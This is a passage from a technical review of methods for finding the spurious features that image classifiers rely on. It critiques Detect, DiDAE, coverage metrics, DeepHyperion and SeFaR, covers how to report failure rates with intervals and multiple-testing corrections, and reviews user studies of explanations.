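| SmoothGrad | 0.581 | 5.8 seconds |
| Finite differences | 0.062 | 139.5 seconds |

The standard deviations were more than twice the averages, so the small advantage of SmoothGrad over the plain gradient may not mean much. The poor result for finite differences is surprising, since that estimate should approach the gradient as its step shrinks. The step size or rounding errors may explain the difference, and a better step size might make black-box screening more useful.

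The 10-unit move in step 3 is harder to justify. Chen and colleagues chose it to produce visible changes without artefacts, and argue that style parameters lie in stable numerical ranges. But 10 units is 50 standard deviations for a channel with a standard deviation of 0.2, and only five for one with a standard deviation of 2. A channel may therefore count as influential because Detect moved it unusually far, rather than because the classifier is unusually sensitive to it. Scaling each move by the channel's standard deviation, as Wu and colleagues do when they look for the channels behind a feature, would make the results easier to compare.

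The fall needed to meet the 40% threshold also depends on the seed image. A logit of 10 has to fall by 4, but a logit of 0.5 has to fall by only 0.2, so more channels will count as influential for images near the decision boundary. A 40% fall in the logit can also correspond to a smaller fall in probability. In a two-class problem, reducing the logit from 5 to 3 lowers the probability only from 99.3% to 95.3%.

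In step 4, the prompt instructs the model to check whether glasses appeared or disappeared and to ignore changes such as lighting. This criterion is clear, but it puts some debatable cases in the spurious class. Suppose a channel makes the frames thinner and the classifier becomes less confident. The person is still wearing glasses, so Detect labels the channel spurious, even though the classifier is responding to the glasses themselves. Chen and colleagues found that frame style was among the main spurious features. This fits their definition, but a developer would probably worry less about frame style than about clothing, which was also on the list.

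They chose the vision-language model by comparing several models' judgements with those of humans. After they removed inattentive participants, agreement was generally high on whether a face wore glasses. Judging whether an edit had changed a relevant feature was harder.

### Speed and distance from the decision boundary

Chen and colleagues compared Detect with Mimicry, a black-box test generator from *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024). Mimicry blends the latent code of a seed with that of a rival class, layer by layer. They also included a simplified version of Detect that skips the relevance check and tries every sensitive channel. This version suits the dog-breed task, where a vision-language model may lack the expertise to judge relevance, and the car task, where every generated image shows a car and the correct label should never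 change.

| Task | Method | Seconds | Change in the image | Distance from the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Detect | 1.3 | 0.084 | 0.035 |
| | Simplified Detect | 1.3 | 0.088 | 0.060 |
| | Mimicry | 96.8 | 0.250 | 2.996 |
| Gender | Detect | 1.3 | 0.098 | 2.442 |
| | Simplified Detect | 3.8 | 0.115 | 0.566 |
| | Mimicry | 96.3 | 0.247 | 1.867 |
| Cars | Simplified Detect | 3.2 | 0.094 | 0.644 |
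| | Mimicry | 51.0 | 0.251 | 0.259 |
| Dog breeds | Simplified Detect | 3.7 | 0.073 | 0.457 |
| | Mimicry | 12.3 | 0.281 | 0.422 |

Detect changed the images less than Mimicry in every task, as expected from a method that moves a single channel. It came much closer to the decision boundary for eyeglasses, which one channel can add or remove. Mimicry got closer for cars, and there was no clear difference for dogs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the car detector is robust enough to need broader changes than one channel can make. For gender, the full version of Detect ended further from the boundary than Mimicry. Gender depends on many features, so restricting the search to a few relevant channels can leave out changes that would have shifted the classifier's output further.

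Detect's total of 1.3 seconds for eyeglasses probably excludes SmoothGrad screening, which took 5.8 seconds in the earlier experiment. Including it would bring the total to about 7 seconds, still far less than Mimicry's 97. For dogs, the total would be about 9.5 seconds against Mimicry's 12.3, a small advantage. Detect also uses gradients, which Mimicry doesn't need. If Detect used finite differences instead, screening alone would take longer than Mimicry's entire search.

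### Two accurate classifiers with different weaknesses

Detect's main result on spurious features comes from two eyeglasses classifiers. One was ResNet50, a convolutional network whose layers were all trained for the task. The other used SWAG, a vision transformer whose pretrained layers stayed fixed while a small classifier on top learned the task. Chen and colleagues chose SWAG because earlier work reported that it resists spurious features. They ran Detect on 88 seed faces and kept only the channels that influenced more than one image.

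| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on eyeglasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential images, kept and total | 415 of 548 | 168 of 524 |
| Influential channels, kept and total | 94 of 236 | 60 of 450 |
| Relevant and spurious images | 329 and 86 | 55 and 113 |
| Relevant and spurious channels | 68 and 36 | 39 and 56 |
| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The relevance ratio is meant to be the share of influential channels that are relevant. On this measure, SWAG depends more on features unrelated to glasses, although its test accuracy is almost as high.

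The channel counts don't add up, however. ResNet50 has 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels, or 104 in all, but only 94 channels were kept. SWAG has 39 and 56, or 95 in all, from 60 kept channels. The likeliest explanation is that some channels are in both classes. If every kept channel is in at least one of them, the counts are:

| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 58 | 4 |
| Spurious only | 26 | 21 |
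| Both | 10 | 35 |

More than half of SWAG's channels would then have been relevant for some images and spurious for others. A majority vote should give each channel a single class, so the published totals were probably compiled from judgements of individual images. The overlap could come from channels that change two features, or from mistakes by the vision-language model. The fixed step could also cause it, since the same step might remove thin glasses from one face but only shrink heavy frames on another.

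The published ratio divides by the sum of the two classes, so it counts the overlapping channels twice. Dividing by the number of kept channels gives 68/94 = 0.72 for ResNet50 and 39/60 = 0.65 for SWAG. Counting images instead gives 329/415 = 0.79 and 55/168 = 0.33. ResNet50 has the higher ratio each time, but its lead is much larger in the image count.

The rule for keeping channels also affects the comparison. It retained about three-quarters of ResNet50's influential images but only a third of SWAG's, because SWAG's were spread over many more channels. Classifying the other two-thirds could change SWAG's ratio considerably.

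Counts of spurious features also grow with the number of seeds, because by definition one pair of images is enough to make a feature spurious. Suppose an irrelevant channel crosses the threshold on 1% of faces, independently from one face to the next. With 88 seeds, it has a 59% chance of crossing at least once and a 22% chance of crossing at least twice, which is enough to pass the selection rule. With 500 seeds, the chance of at least two crossings is 96%. Lowering the threshold also raises the count. A total such as "36 spurious channels" therefore can't be compared with a total from a study that used a different threshold or number of seeds. The proportion of seed images on which each channel crossed the threshold would be easier to compare.

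SWAG's main spurious features were broad, including face width, lighting intensity and exposure. ResNet50 was more sensitive to local features such as frame style, eyebrow height and clothing. The spurious features for YOLOv8, the car detector in the tests, included colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint.

The eyebrow finding agrees with ZOOM's result for another ResNet50 trained to detect glasses, which is some evidence that the dependence is real. However, both studies used a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ faces, so both results could come from a channel that changes the eyebrows and the top of the frames together.

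Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping SWAG's pretrained layers fixed prevented it from adapting to the task. But the two models also differ in architecture and in their original training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Retraining SWAG with no layers fixed and then repeating the search would test the explanation.

### Comparison with clustered heatmaps

Testers can also look for spurious features without a generator. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) makes a heatmap for each test image showing which pixels contributed to the classifier's decision, then groups similar heatmaps. If a classifier recognises horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the image, the heatmaps that highlight that corner should form their own group.

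Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of SpRAy and ran it on the eyeglasses task. The method suggested nine groups, but a plot of the heatmaps showed a mostly continuous spread. Many heatmaps highlighted the area around the eyes, which contains both the glasses and the eyebrows, so they don't show whether the classifier depends on the frames or on the height of the eyebrows. Changing an eyebrow channel can separate these two possibilities, as long as the channel doesn't also change the frames.

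Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with groups that are very rare in the data. Their evidence is independent of Detect and comes from datasets with known spurious features. The comparison by Chen and colleagues had no known answer, so it shows that SpRAy's groups were hard to interpret, but not how many of Detect's findings were correct. It would be fairer to plant a dependence on bangs in a classifier, as Luo and colleagues did, and test both methods on it.

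### Searching without gradients

A company that buys access to a vision model may be able to submit images but not compute gradients. It could still run AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2, because AttFind needs only the classifier's outputs. This combination worked well for faces, but it takes a very large number of images and can find only features that StyleGAN2 can generate.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) present DiDAE, an alternative that doesn't use StyleGAN. It extends a workshop paper, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026). DiDAE starts with a foundation model, a network such as CLIP that has already learned to represent many kinds of image. It keeps this network fixed and trains a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, to turn the network's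 representations back into images.

| Method | Access to the system under test | Work needed for a new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradients | gradients | compute the gradients again |
| StylEx | gradients for training, outputs for the search | train a new generator |
| ZOOM | gradients | run the search again |
| Detect | gradients, or 9,088 extra images per seed | run the search again |
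| DiDAE | outputs | fit a linear approximation of the classifier |

DiDAE takes its latent directions from a dictionary. A tester can build the dictionary from labelled features, from the directions of greatest variation, or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few active directions out of thousands. If z is the representation of an image, vₖ a direction and cₖ the image's current position along it, the edit is

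z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ)vₖ.

The new position c′ₖ is the highest or lowest value seen in a validation set. The step size therefore varies by direction, whereas Detect moves every channel by the same amount. Several other features of the representation can still form a combination that never occurs in real images.

To find the directions that change the classifier's output, DiDAE fits a linear approximation P(z) = w·z + b to that output. The approximation predicts that the classifier's answer will flip after a move of −P(z)/(w·vₖ) along a direction vₖ. For example, if P(z) is 2 and w·vₖ is −0.5, the move must be 4 units. If the validation set allows only 3, DiDAE skips that direction for the image. Otherwise it generates the edited image and runs the real classifier on it. DiDAE counts a flip only if the classifier's answer changes and the foundation model confirms that the image moved the right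 way along the direction.

This final check made a large difference in a test with fireboats and lifeboats. Bender and colleagues chose training images that would make a jet of water a shortcut for recognising fireboats. The linear approximation predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, of which 109 occurred in the real classifier and 92 passed both checks. Another direction, automatically named "hertfordshire", would have ranked second by predicted flips, with 309, but only four passed. Detect's threshold test in step 3 serves a similar purpose, because it measures the effect of a complete move instead of relying on the gradient.

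DiDAE also found a shortcut that nobody had planted, in a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. Moving along a direction named "tracks" produced 40 confirmed flips. But many of these edits removed the car and left only a view down the rails, which the classifier labelled a freight car. These edits are evidence that the scene influences the classifier's output, but they change more than one feature, and neither label is correct for an empty track.

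On simple images of squares, DiDAE produced about 48 edited images per second, against 0.02 for SCE, a strong method that uses gradients. Its advantage was much smaller on microscope images of tissue, at 0.35 against 0.02. On faces, SCE changed the classifier's answer more reliably than DiDAE did. Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with several other diffusion-based methods but not with Detect or StylEx, so we have no direct evidence on whether DiDAE finds spurious features better than a StyleGAN search.

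The directions still need checking when the generator changes. For the images of squares, a dictionary built from the directions of greatest variation separated the foreground and background colours but mixed horizontal with vertical position. DiDAE can confirm that an edit moved along such a direction, but not that the direction corresponds to a single feature.

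## Reporting failures by feature: rates, interactions and coverage

A search for influential features gives a tester pairs of images, each made up of a seed that the classifier labels correctly and a variant that it mislabels. One pair shows that a failure exists, but a developer deciding whether to fix it also needs to know how often it happens, over what part of the feature's range, and what else changed in the images.

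Suppose a tester generates 100 sevens with strokes about 3 pixels thick, all of which the classifier reads correctly, and makes three thinner versions of each. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Stroke thickness | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.5 pixels | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 pixels | 3 of 100 | 3% | 1% to 8% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 pixels | 12 of 100 | 12% | 7% to 20% |

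Pooling the three rows would give 15 failures in 300, or 5%, and hide that most of the failures involve the thinnest strokes.

The entry should also name the version of the classifier, the generator and the latent direction. It should state the oracle, which here is a wrong answer on an image that two people still read as a 7. For each row, it should give the average and largest change in slant, width and any other feature the tester can measure. It should also include example pairs, which the tester should draw at random from the failures because the most striking ones are often those in which the generator has spoiled the image.

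These rates apply to the sevens this generator produces. They don't measure how often such thin strokes occur in real use, which matters when the report is used in a safety argument.

### How precise a rate is

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

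With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the middle of the Wilson interval is 0.134 and the half-width is 0.064, so it runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 5.6% to 18.4%, which is close enough. But for 0 failures in 100 tests, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 3.7%.

Both formulas assume independent trials. If the tester makes the 100 images from only ten sevens, with ten thin versions of each, one oddly shaped seven could account for ten of the 12 failures. The number of seeds then limits the precision more than the number of images does. A report should give both counts, and a cautious tester will compute the interval as if each seed were a single trial.

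### Screening thousands of channels

StyleGAN2's face model has 6,048 style channels that can alter shape. Suppose that moving any one of them makes the classifier fail on 5% of seeds. With 100 seeds, a given channel has a 0.43% chance of producing 12 or more failures, so about 26 of the 6,048 channels will do so by chance. Each of those 26 has a 95% interval that starts at 7% or higher, above the true rate of 5%. A report that listed only the worst channels would wrongly suggest that these 26 cause more failures than the others.

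One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of channels. With 6,048 channels, the interval for 12 failures in 100 widens to about 4% to 33%, which includes the true rate. This protects against false discoveries, but confirming a real one takes a lot of data.

A remedy that takes less work is to test the 26 channels again on new seeds. In this example, there is about one chance in ten that any of them reaches 12 failures a second time. The report should give the second set of rates and say how many channels the tester screened. The first set is inflated because the tester chose the worst channels. Ranking channels by gradient has the same problem if the tester counts failures on the seeds that produced the ranking.

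### Counting the combinations that the tests reached

A list of failures doesn't show which cases the tester never tried. Software testers measure this with coverage, the share of a given set of cases that the tests have reached. For ordinary programs, the cases might be lines of code. Image classifiers need a different set, and several research groups have derived one from the latent space of a variational autoencoder.

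In *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) divide the range of each latent coordinate into k sections of equal probability. If one coordinate happened to encode stroke thickness, three sections would roughly correspond to thin, medium and thick. A test set reaches full k-section manifold combination coverage when every combination of sections contains at least one image. Their experiment used eight coordinates with three sections each, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations.

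They compared this measure with neuron coverage, the share of the classifier's neurons that the tests activate, on a large set of handwritten digits. Test sets containing a single digit covered between 14% and 30% of the combinations, and a test set with all ten digits covered 84%. Neuron coverage was between 73% and 74% in every case, so it could not distinguish a test set of only zeros from one with every digit.

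The number of combinations grows too fast for this to work on richer images. One of the autoencoders that Dola and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 63 useful coordinates, and with 20 sections each there are more than 10⁸¹ combinations. Their measure, Input Distribution Coverage, asks only for combinations of a few coordinates at a time. Its steps are:

1. Discard unrealistic images. Their filter trains the encoder a little further on each test image and records how much more probable the image becomes. A large gain means that the image is unlike the training data.
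2. Encode each remaining image, using the mean that the encoder outputs for each coordinate.
3. Drop the noise coordinates, the ones that carry almost no information about the image. Dola and colleagues drop a coordinate if its average divergence from the prior is below 0.01.
4. Discard any image whose code lies unusually near to or far from the origin. Most points of a many-dimensional normal distribution lie in a shell around the origin, and the tester decides how much of the distribution the shell should contain.
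5. Divide each useful coordinate into bins of equal probability.
6. Choose a number t, list every combination of t bins from different coordinates that the tests contain, and divide by the number of such combinations possible inside the shell.

If every combination is possible, d useful coordinates with b bins each give

C(d, t) · bᵗ

combinations, where C(d, t) is the number of ways to choose t coordinates out of d. Five coordinates in three bins, taken in pairs, give C(5, 2) × 3² = 10 × 9 = 90. (Dola and colleagues require an even number of bins, so three bins fit Byun and Rayadurgam's scheme better, but the count works in the same way.) Each image covers ten of the 90 pairs, one for each pair of coordinates. Nine images would be enough if no pair ever had to appear twice, but with five coordinates some repetition is unavoidable, and the smallest set that covers all 90 has 11 images. Covering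 every combination of all five coordinates would take 243.

Dola and colleagues illustrate the steps with four dSprites images. The filter rejects one, which is entirely black. Five of their autoencoder's ten coordinates are noise, and the other five are divided into four bins each, for a total of 20. With t = 1, the three remaining images fall into 11 of the 20 bins, so coverage is 55%. Decoding two codes chosen from the nine empty bins gives two new images that raise coverage to 100%.

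### What a coverage figure is worth

The researchers used dSprites to check that coverage responds to variety and not just to the number of images. They added either images with a new feature value, such as a larger scale, or about nine times as many images with values already in the test set. Before coverage levelled off, the new values raised it more in 585 of 750 comparisons. The exception was orientation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

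The evidence that coverage predicts errors is weaker. Dola and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But they built each test set by adding images to the previous one, so neither number could fall. Two sequences that only rise will have a rank correlation close to 1 even if they are unrelated.

In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) drew many separate subsets of images and grouped each classifier's errors into distinct faults. Input Distribution Coverage was strongly related to the share of faults that a subset revealed, but the relationship was mostly far from a straight line, so 80% coverage doesn't mean that the tests would find 80% of the faults. The shape of the relationship also differed between classifiers. Predicting the share of faults from coverage required fitting a separate curve for each classifier,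 and the typical error was still 18 percentage points. Mutation testing, which checks whether the tests can tell the classifier from deliberately damaged copies of it, had a typical error of 9 points.

The coverage percentage also depends on the tester's choices. Dola and colleagues chose 20 bins because that kept the standard test sets below 80% and left room to see increases. Different autoencoders gave different figures for the same images. Testers should report these settings and should not compare coverage figures from different autoencoders.

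Coverage has a large advantage over attribution because it doesn't require knowing what each coordinate means. If a coordinate mixes thickness with slant, filling all its bins still ensures some variety in the tests. But if the failures cluster in one bin, the tester can't tell whether thin strokes or slanted ones are to blame. Dola and colleagues say that a feature may be spread over several coordinates, or share one with others, without making coverage useless. But coverage misses any feature that the autoencoder failed to encode, such as fine detail that it blurs away.

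### Generating tests to fill the gaps

*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) turns the measure into a test generator, CIT4DNN. It computes a covering array, a compact list of bin combinations that includes every group of t bins at least once, then picks a code from each row and decodes it. The tests therefore have full coverage by construction. The paper's digit model has nine useful coordinates with 20 bins each, which makes 84 × 8,000 = 672,000 three-way combinations, and CIT4DNN covered them with 14,658 images.

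The tester can also restrict the codes to a thin outer shell, where images are rare. Random sampling hardly ever hits such a shell. For digits in one rare region, it produced 1.5 billion codes in an hour and covered only 88% of the combinations, while CIT4DNN covered all of them in 74 seconds.

| Dataset | Faults among ordinary images | Faults among rare images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 768 of 14,658 (5%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (20%) |
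| Clothing | 4,341 of 17,777 (24%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27%) |
| Simulated driving | 1,567 of 26,028 (6%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6%) |

A "fault" here means only that two networks trained for the same task disagree, so the much higher fault rate for rare digits may not mean a much higher failure rate. The count leaves out every image that both networks get wrong, and it includes images that no longer show a clear digit, which are probably more common in the outer shell. Someone would have to inspect a sample of the 3,145 faults before they could be reported as failures.

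### Maps with named axes

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) starts from features that people have named. Human assessors label the properties they notice in sample inputs, such as boldness or discontinuity in handwriting. The developers then look for a formula that measures each property. Two features, such as boldness and discontinuity, form the axes of a grid.

DeepHyperion fills the grid by trial and error. It represents each digit as a set of curves, takes a digit from a random filled cell and shifts its curves slightly. It then measures the new digit's features to find which cell the digit belongs in. It puts the new digit there if the cell is empty or if the classifier does worse on the new digit than on the one already there. "Worse" means a smaller gap between the classifier's confidence in the right answer and its highest confidence in a wrong one.

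The resulting map is easy to read. If the misclassified digits cluster in the corner for faint, broken strokes, the developer can see that the failures found tend to combine those two features. However, each cell holds only the digit found that the classifier handled worst, so a misclassified digit shows that failure is possible there but not how common it is. Estimating a failure rate would require many digits per cell, sampled without regard to how the classifier handles them.

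The axes are useful only if their formulas measure the features they name. Zohdinasab and colleagues checked their formulas against human ratings and found correlations of 0.90 for discontinuity, 0.67 for boldness, 0.43 for rotation and 0.05 for smoothness. A smoothness axis would therefore have had almost no relation to human ratings of smoothness. Even a good axis isn't enough to attribute a failure to its feature, because two digits in neighbouring cells along a boldness axis can differ in many other ways.

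CIT4DNN did well on these maps even though it has no named features. Its ordinary and rare digits together took less than two minutes to generate and filled more cells than a later version of DeepHyperion did in an hour. A tester could therefore use latent coverage to spread out the tests and named features to describe where the failures occur.

### Asking for a change in words

Image editors that follow written instructions offer another way to get named features. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) took a first step by starting from written requirements, such as that a driving network must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in its lane. The precondition (a vehicle that close ahead) describes the image a text-to-image model should generate, and the postcondition (not accelerating) is the test oracle. An off-the-shelf model drew cars driving the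 wrong way and changed the camera height, so the researchers fine-tuned it on training images that met each precondition. RBT4DNN can find violations, but each image is new, so there is no seed image to compare it with and a failure can't be attributed to a single feature.

Its successor, SeFaR, edits existing images instead. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, have the user list features that should make no difference to the requirement and arrange them in trees. Under "vehicle in front", for example, come colour and type, and under colour come black, green, blue and a blank for colours nobody listed. The test then runs in rounds:

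1. Take 100 images on which the network meets the requirement.
2. For each feature at the current level of the tree, instruct the editor to change that feature and keep the rest of the scene. Do this ten times per image, which gives 1,000 variants.
3. Run the network and collect the variants that violate the postcondition.
4. Ask a vision-language model how each of these differs from its seed, and group similar answers, such as "blue" and "dark blue".
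5. Use the commonest groups as the features for the next round.

The first round replaced the whole vehicle, and the second changed only its colour or only its type. The third tried specific colours, including teal, which the vision-language model had found but the user had not listed.

The last round matters because the most common change among failures isn't necessarily their cause. Blue appeared in 69% of one set of image pairs, but when the editor was deliberately used to turn vehicles blue, only 11.3% of the images failed, compared with 39.7% for green. Blue may have been common in the pairs because the editor tends to turn cars blue.

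| Requirement | Change | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Don't accelerate towards a vehicle within 10 metres | green vehicle | 39.7% |
| | blue vehicle | 11.3% |
| | truck | 10.5% |
| | green truck | 25.5% |
| Don't steer left from the leftmost lane | lighting | 29.1% |
| | traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | dust storm | 2.4% |

Mozumder and colleagues give no intervals. If the 1,000 images are treated as independent trials, the rate for green vehicles is between 37% and 43%. But the images are edits of only 100 seeds, ten per seed, and if all ten tended to pass or fail together, the interval would be more like 31% to 50%. That would still be well above the corresponding interval for trucks, 6% to 18%.

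### Do two features interact?

SeFaR's results for pairs of features are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose green paint and a truck's shape each caused failures independently of the other. The rate for green trucks would then be

1 − (1 − 0.397)(1 − 0.105) = 0.46.

The measured failure rate for green trucks is 25.5%, lower than for green vehicles in general, so the interaction between color and vehicle type reduces failures here. Some images that fail with a green car must pass with a green truck, perhaps because a truck fills more of the view and is harder to miss.

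For lighting and the traffic-light pole, the same formula predicts 48%, and SeFaR measured 51.3%. Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the network's weakness. The combined rate is higher than the rate for either change alone, but it's about what one would expect if the two changes caused failures on different images and didn't affect each other.

A tester can check whether two feature changes interact by running every seed four ways: unedited, with the first change, with the second, and with both. Seeds that fail only with both changes are evidence of a harmful interaction, and seeds that fail with one change but pass with both are evidence of a protective one. A report should count the two kinds separately.

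### Does the requirement still apply?

If an edit removes the vehicle in front, accelerating no longer counts as a failure. Mozumder and colleagues therefore checked whether the edited images still met the precondition, using trained classifiers for the two sets of road images and a vision-language model for the Mars images. On average, 93.4% of the images passed.

Part of the shortfall comes from the classifiers used to check the images. Those for the driving images were 94.5% accurate on average, so they would reject some good images even if every edit were perfect. The worst results came from background changes in scenes where a green light controls the lane, with only 71.4% of images passing after changes to tree density. The researchers inspected a sample of the rejected images and judged that the precondition still held.

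The failure rates appear to include rejected images, because SeFaR's published procedure counts a failure whenever the postcondition is violated. This makes little difference to the largest effects. In the green-light scenes, the network failed on 63.7% of images when the background changed, and the check rejected 15.7%. Even if every rejected image was a failure, 48% of all the images would still be valid failures. But lighting changes in the same scenes caused only 19.2% failures, so rejected images could make a large difference to that rate. It would be better to report failures only among images that pass the check.

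### What text editing gains, and what it leaves open

With text editing, unlike GANSpace or SeFa, the tester names the feature first and can choose any feature the editor can handle. For example, SeFaR tested a Mars rover's vision model on dust storms, although the available data contained none. False discoveries are also less of a problem because the tester doesn't have to search thousands of channels.

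Text instructions give less control over how much a feature changes. A tester can vary a style channel or an autoencoder coordinate continuously and find, for example, the thickness at which a classifier starts to fail. An instruction to make a car green produces varying shades, so the tester can report a failure rate for "green" but not a threshold.

The bigger gap is that SeFaR doesn't test whether *only* the named feature changed. The editor is instructed to preserve everything else but may not do so, and the precondition check covers only what is in the requirement. For example, an edit that paints a car green could also switch off its brake lights. The image would still pass the precondition check because the car would still be within 10 metres and in the same lane. The vision-language model might also miss the change, because it is prompted to look for differences in the feature under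 test.

The same editor painted cars blue and green, so if it damaged the rest of the scene equally often for both colours, the damage can't explain the difference of 28 percentage points between them. Mozumder and colleagues could strengthen this argument by also reporting the failure rate for edits that change nothing important, such as repainting a car in its existing colour.

Research on image editing suggests that unrequested changes are common enough to measure. In *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025), guiding an older editor with a mask of the region to edit raised its preservation score from 0.79 to 0.93. *GIE-Bench* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 examples, scores how well an editor follows the instruction separately from how well it preserves everything else. The 20 experts who rated 5,120 edited images for *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs* (2026) also scored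 preservation separately.

Unrequested changes can build up when a tester applies several edits in a row. *ACEdit* (2026) measures this by having a model rate such changes across the whole picture after ten successive edits, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The base editor scored 3.03 and the improved version 3.85. A second measure compares only the background outside the edited objects, and a tester could apply it directly to SeFaR's recoloured cars. But it wouldn't detect a change to the car's own brake lights, and it makes little sense for a lighting edit, which should change the whole picture. In both cases, the tester has to go back to measuring other features one by one and asking people who don't know the edit instruction what they see.

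## Whether feature-level reports help people debug and repair a model

A developer might read that an eyeglasses classifier missed the glasses on 12% of generated faces after an edit raised the eyebrows. To use this finding, the developer has to see the raised eyebrows in the example pairs, work out what the classifier has learned wrongly, and retrain it so that it stops failing on real people. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, with different tools and participants, so success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next.

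### Do people see the feature that the report names?

*Explaining in Style* includes two user studies of StylEx, the method that trains StyleGAN together with the classifier. In the first, each participant watched four short animations of an image changing along a style channel. The two on the left showed the same channel, and the participant had to pick which of the two on the right also showed it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers ran the task with the top six StylEx channels for each classifier, and again with six channels that Wu and colleagues' method selected from labels.

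| Classifier | StylEx channels | Channels selected from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| Age of a face | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% |

If participants either recognised the channel or guessed, a score of 65% means they recognised it only 30% of the time, because half of their guesses in the other 70% of cases would be correct. A score of 93.3% means they recognised it about 87% of the time. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of participants, so it's hard to say how reliable these differences are.

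In the second study, a different group watched four animations of a single channel and described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the top channel of the age classifier. All the descriptions shared a word for all but one of the StylEx channels, but for fewer than half of the channels selected from labels.

People can therefore recognise these channels and agree on names for them, but the studies don't show that each channel changes only one feature. A channel that always adds glasses and ages the face would do well in both studies. Participants could match it easily, and they would all write "glasses" because they had to name only the most prominent change. If the wrinkles, rather than the glasses, changed the classifier's output, a report using that name would identify the wrong feature.

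Chen and colleagues also recruited people to evaluate Detect, but for the narrower purpose of helping to choose a vision-language model. The 69 crowd workers answered 1,069 questions about the feature that defines the label, such as whether an edit had added or removed glasses. Their answers don't show whether people shown a channel named "eyebrow height" would see the eyebrows move.

Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, tested automatically extracted features as the axes of a map. People found that the images in one cell formed a cohesive group. That is encouraging, but a developer still has to say what the images have in common.

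### Does the explanation sound right?

Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, in *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*, asked software engineering researchers to judge explanations of actual mistakes. Twenty-nine people looked at ten handwritten 5s that a classifier had misread. Each digit came with three explanations:

- its values for three features, namely the number of light pixels, the slant, and the size of the gaps in the stroke;
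- a heatmap from Integrated Gradients, which marks the individual pixels that contributed to the answer;
- a heatmap from LIME, which marks larger patches.

The participants could select every explanation they thought might have caused the mistake, or none. Nineteen people did the same for ten positive film reviews that another classifier had labeled negative.

| Selected as a possible cause | Digits (290 answers) | Film reviews (190 answers) |
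|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
| None of them | 37% | 13% |

Across both tasks, participants rejected all three explanations 28% of the time. For digits, "none" was the most common answer. A majority of participants agreed on an explanation for only two of the ten digits, and both times they chose the Integrated Gradients heatmap. One of the two was a 5 whose top curled round until the digit looked like a 9. The heatmap marked the pixels that closed the loop, and 23 people chose it, while five chose the feature values. None of the three features measures whether a loop is closed, so their values could not have described the problem.

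The results are evidence against using short lists of feature values to explain digit errors. They are weaker evidence about whether an explanation is true, because the participants judged only whether it was plausible and nobody established what had caused each mistake. This is a particular problem for spurious features, since a person asked why a classifier missed a pair of glasses may well reject "because of the eyebrows" even if it is correct. The participants also saw numbers for a single digit, whereas a report from Detect or StylEx would show them the same image before and after an edit.

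The study did find a reason to use more than one kind of explanation, because different kinds grouped the failures in ways that agreed only moderately. Zohdinasab and colleagues grouped 250 misclassified 5s by their feature values and then by their heatmaps, and did the same with 250 misclassified film reviews. Over both tasks, the similarity between the groupings averaged about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A group of 100 inputs would get that score if about 23 of them belonged to a different group under the other method.

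*DEXTER* (2025) trained an age classifier with and without a gender bias, and 100 crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how far written reports reflected whether the bias was present. Knowing whether the classifier was biased is an improvement on the digit study. But a worker can give a high rating simply because the report mentions gender, so the task tests the report more than the worker's ability to use it to find a defect.

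### Can people find a known bias?

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, ran a stricter test, in which participants had to work out for themselves what a classifier relied on. The images showed two kinds of computer-drawn animal, each made of eight blocks. Peekies have one pair of legs shifted inwards, and Stretchies have them shifted outwards. In a narrow range of leg positions the two are impossible to tell apart, and there the researchers made Stretchies redder and Peekies bluer, which made colour useful for classification. They also made the shape of the blocks vary with leg position, without adding information about the class. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

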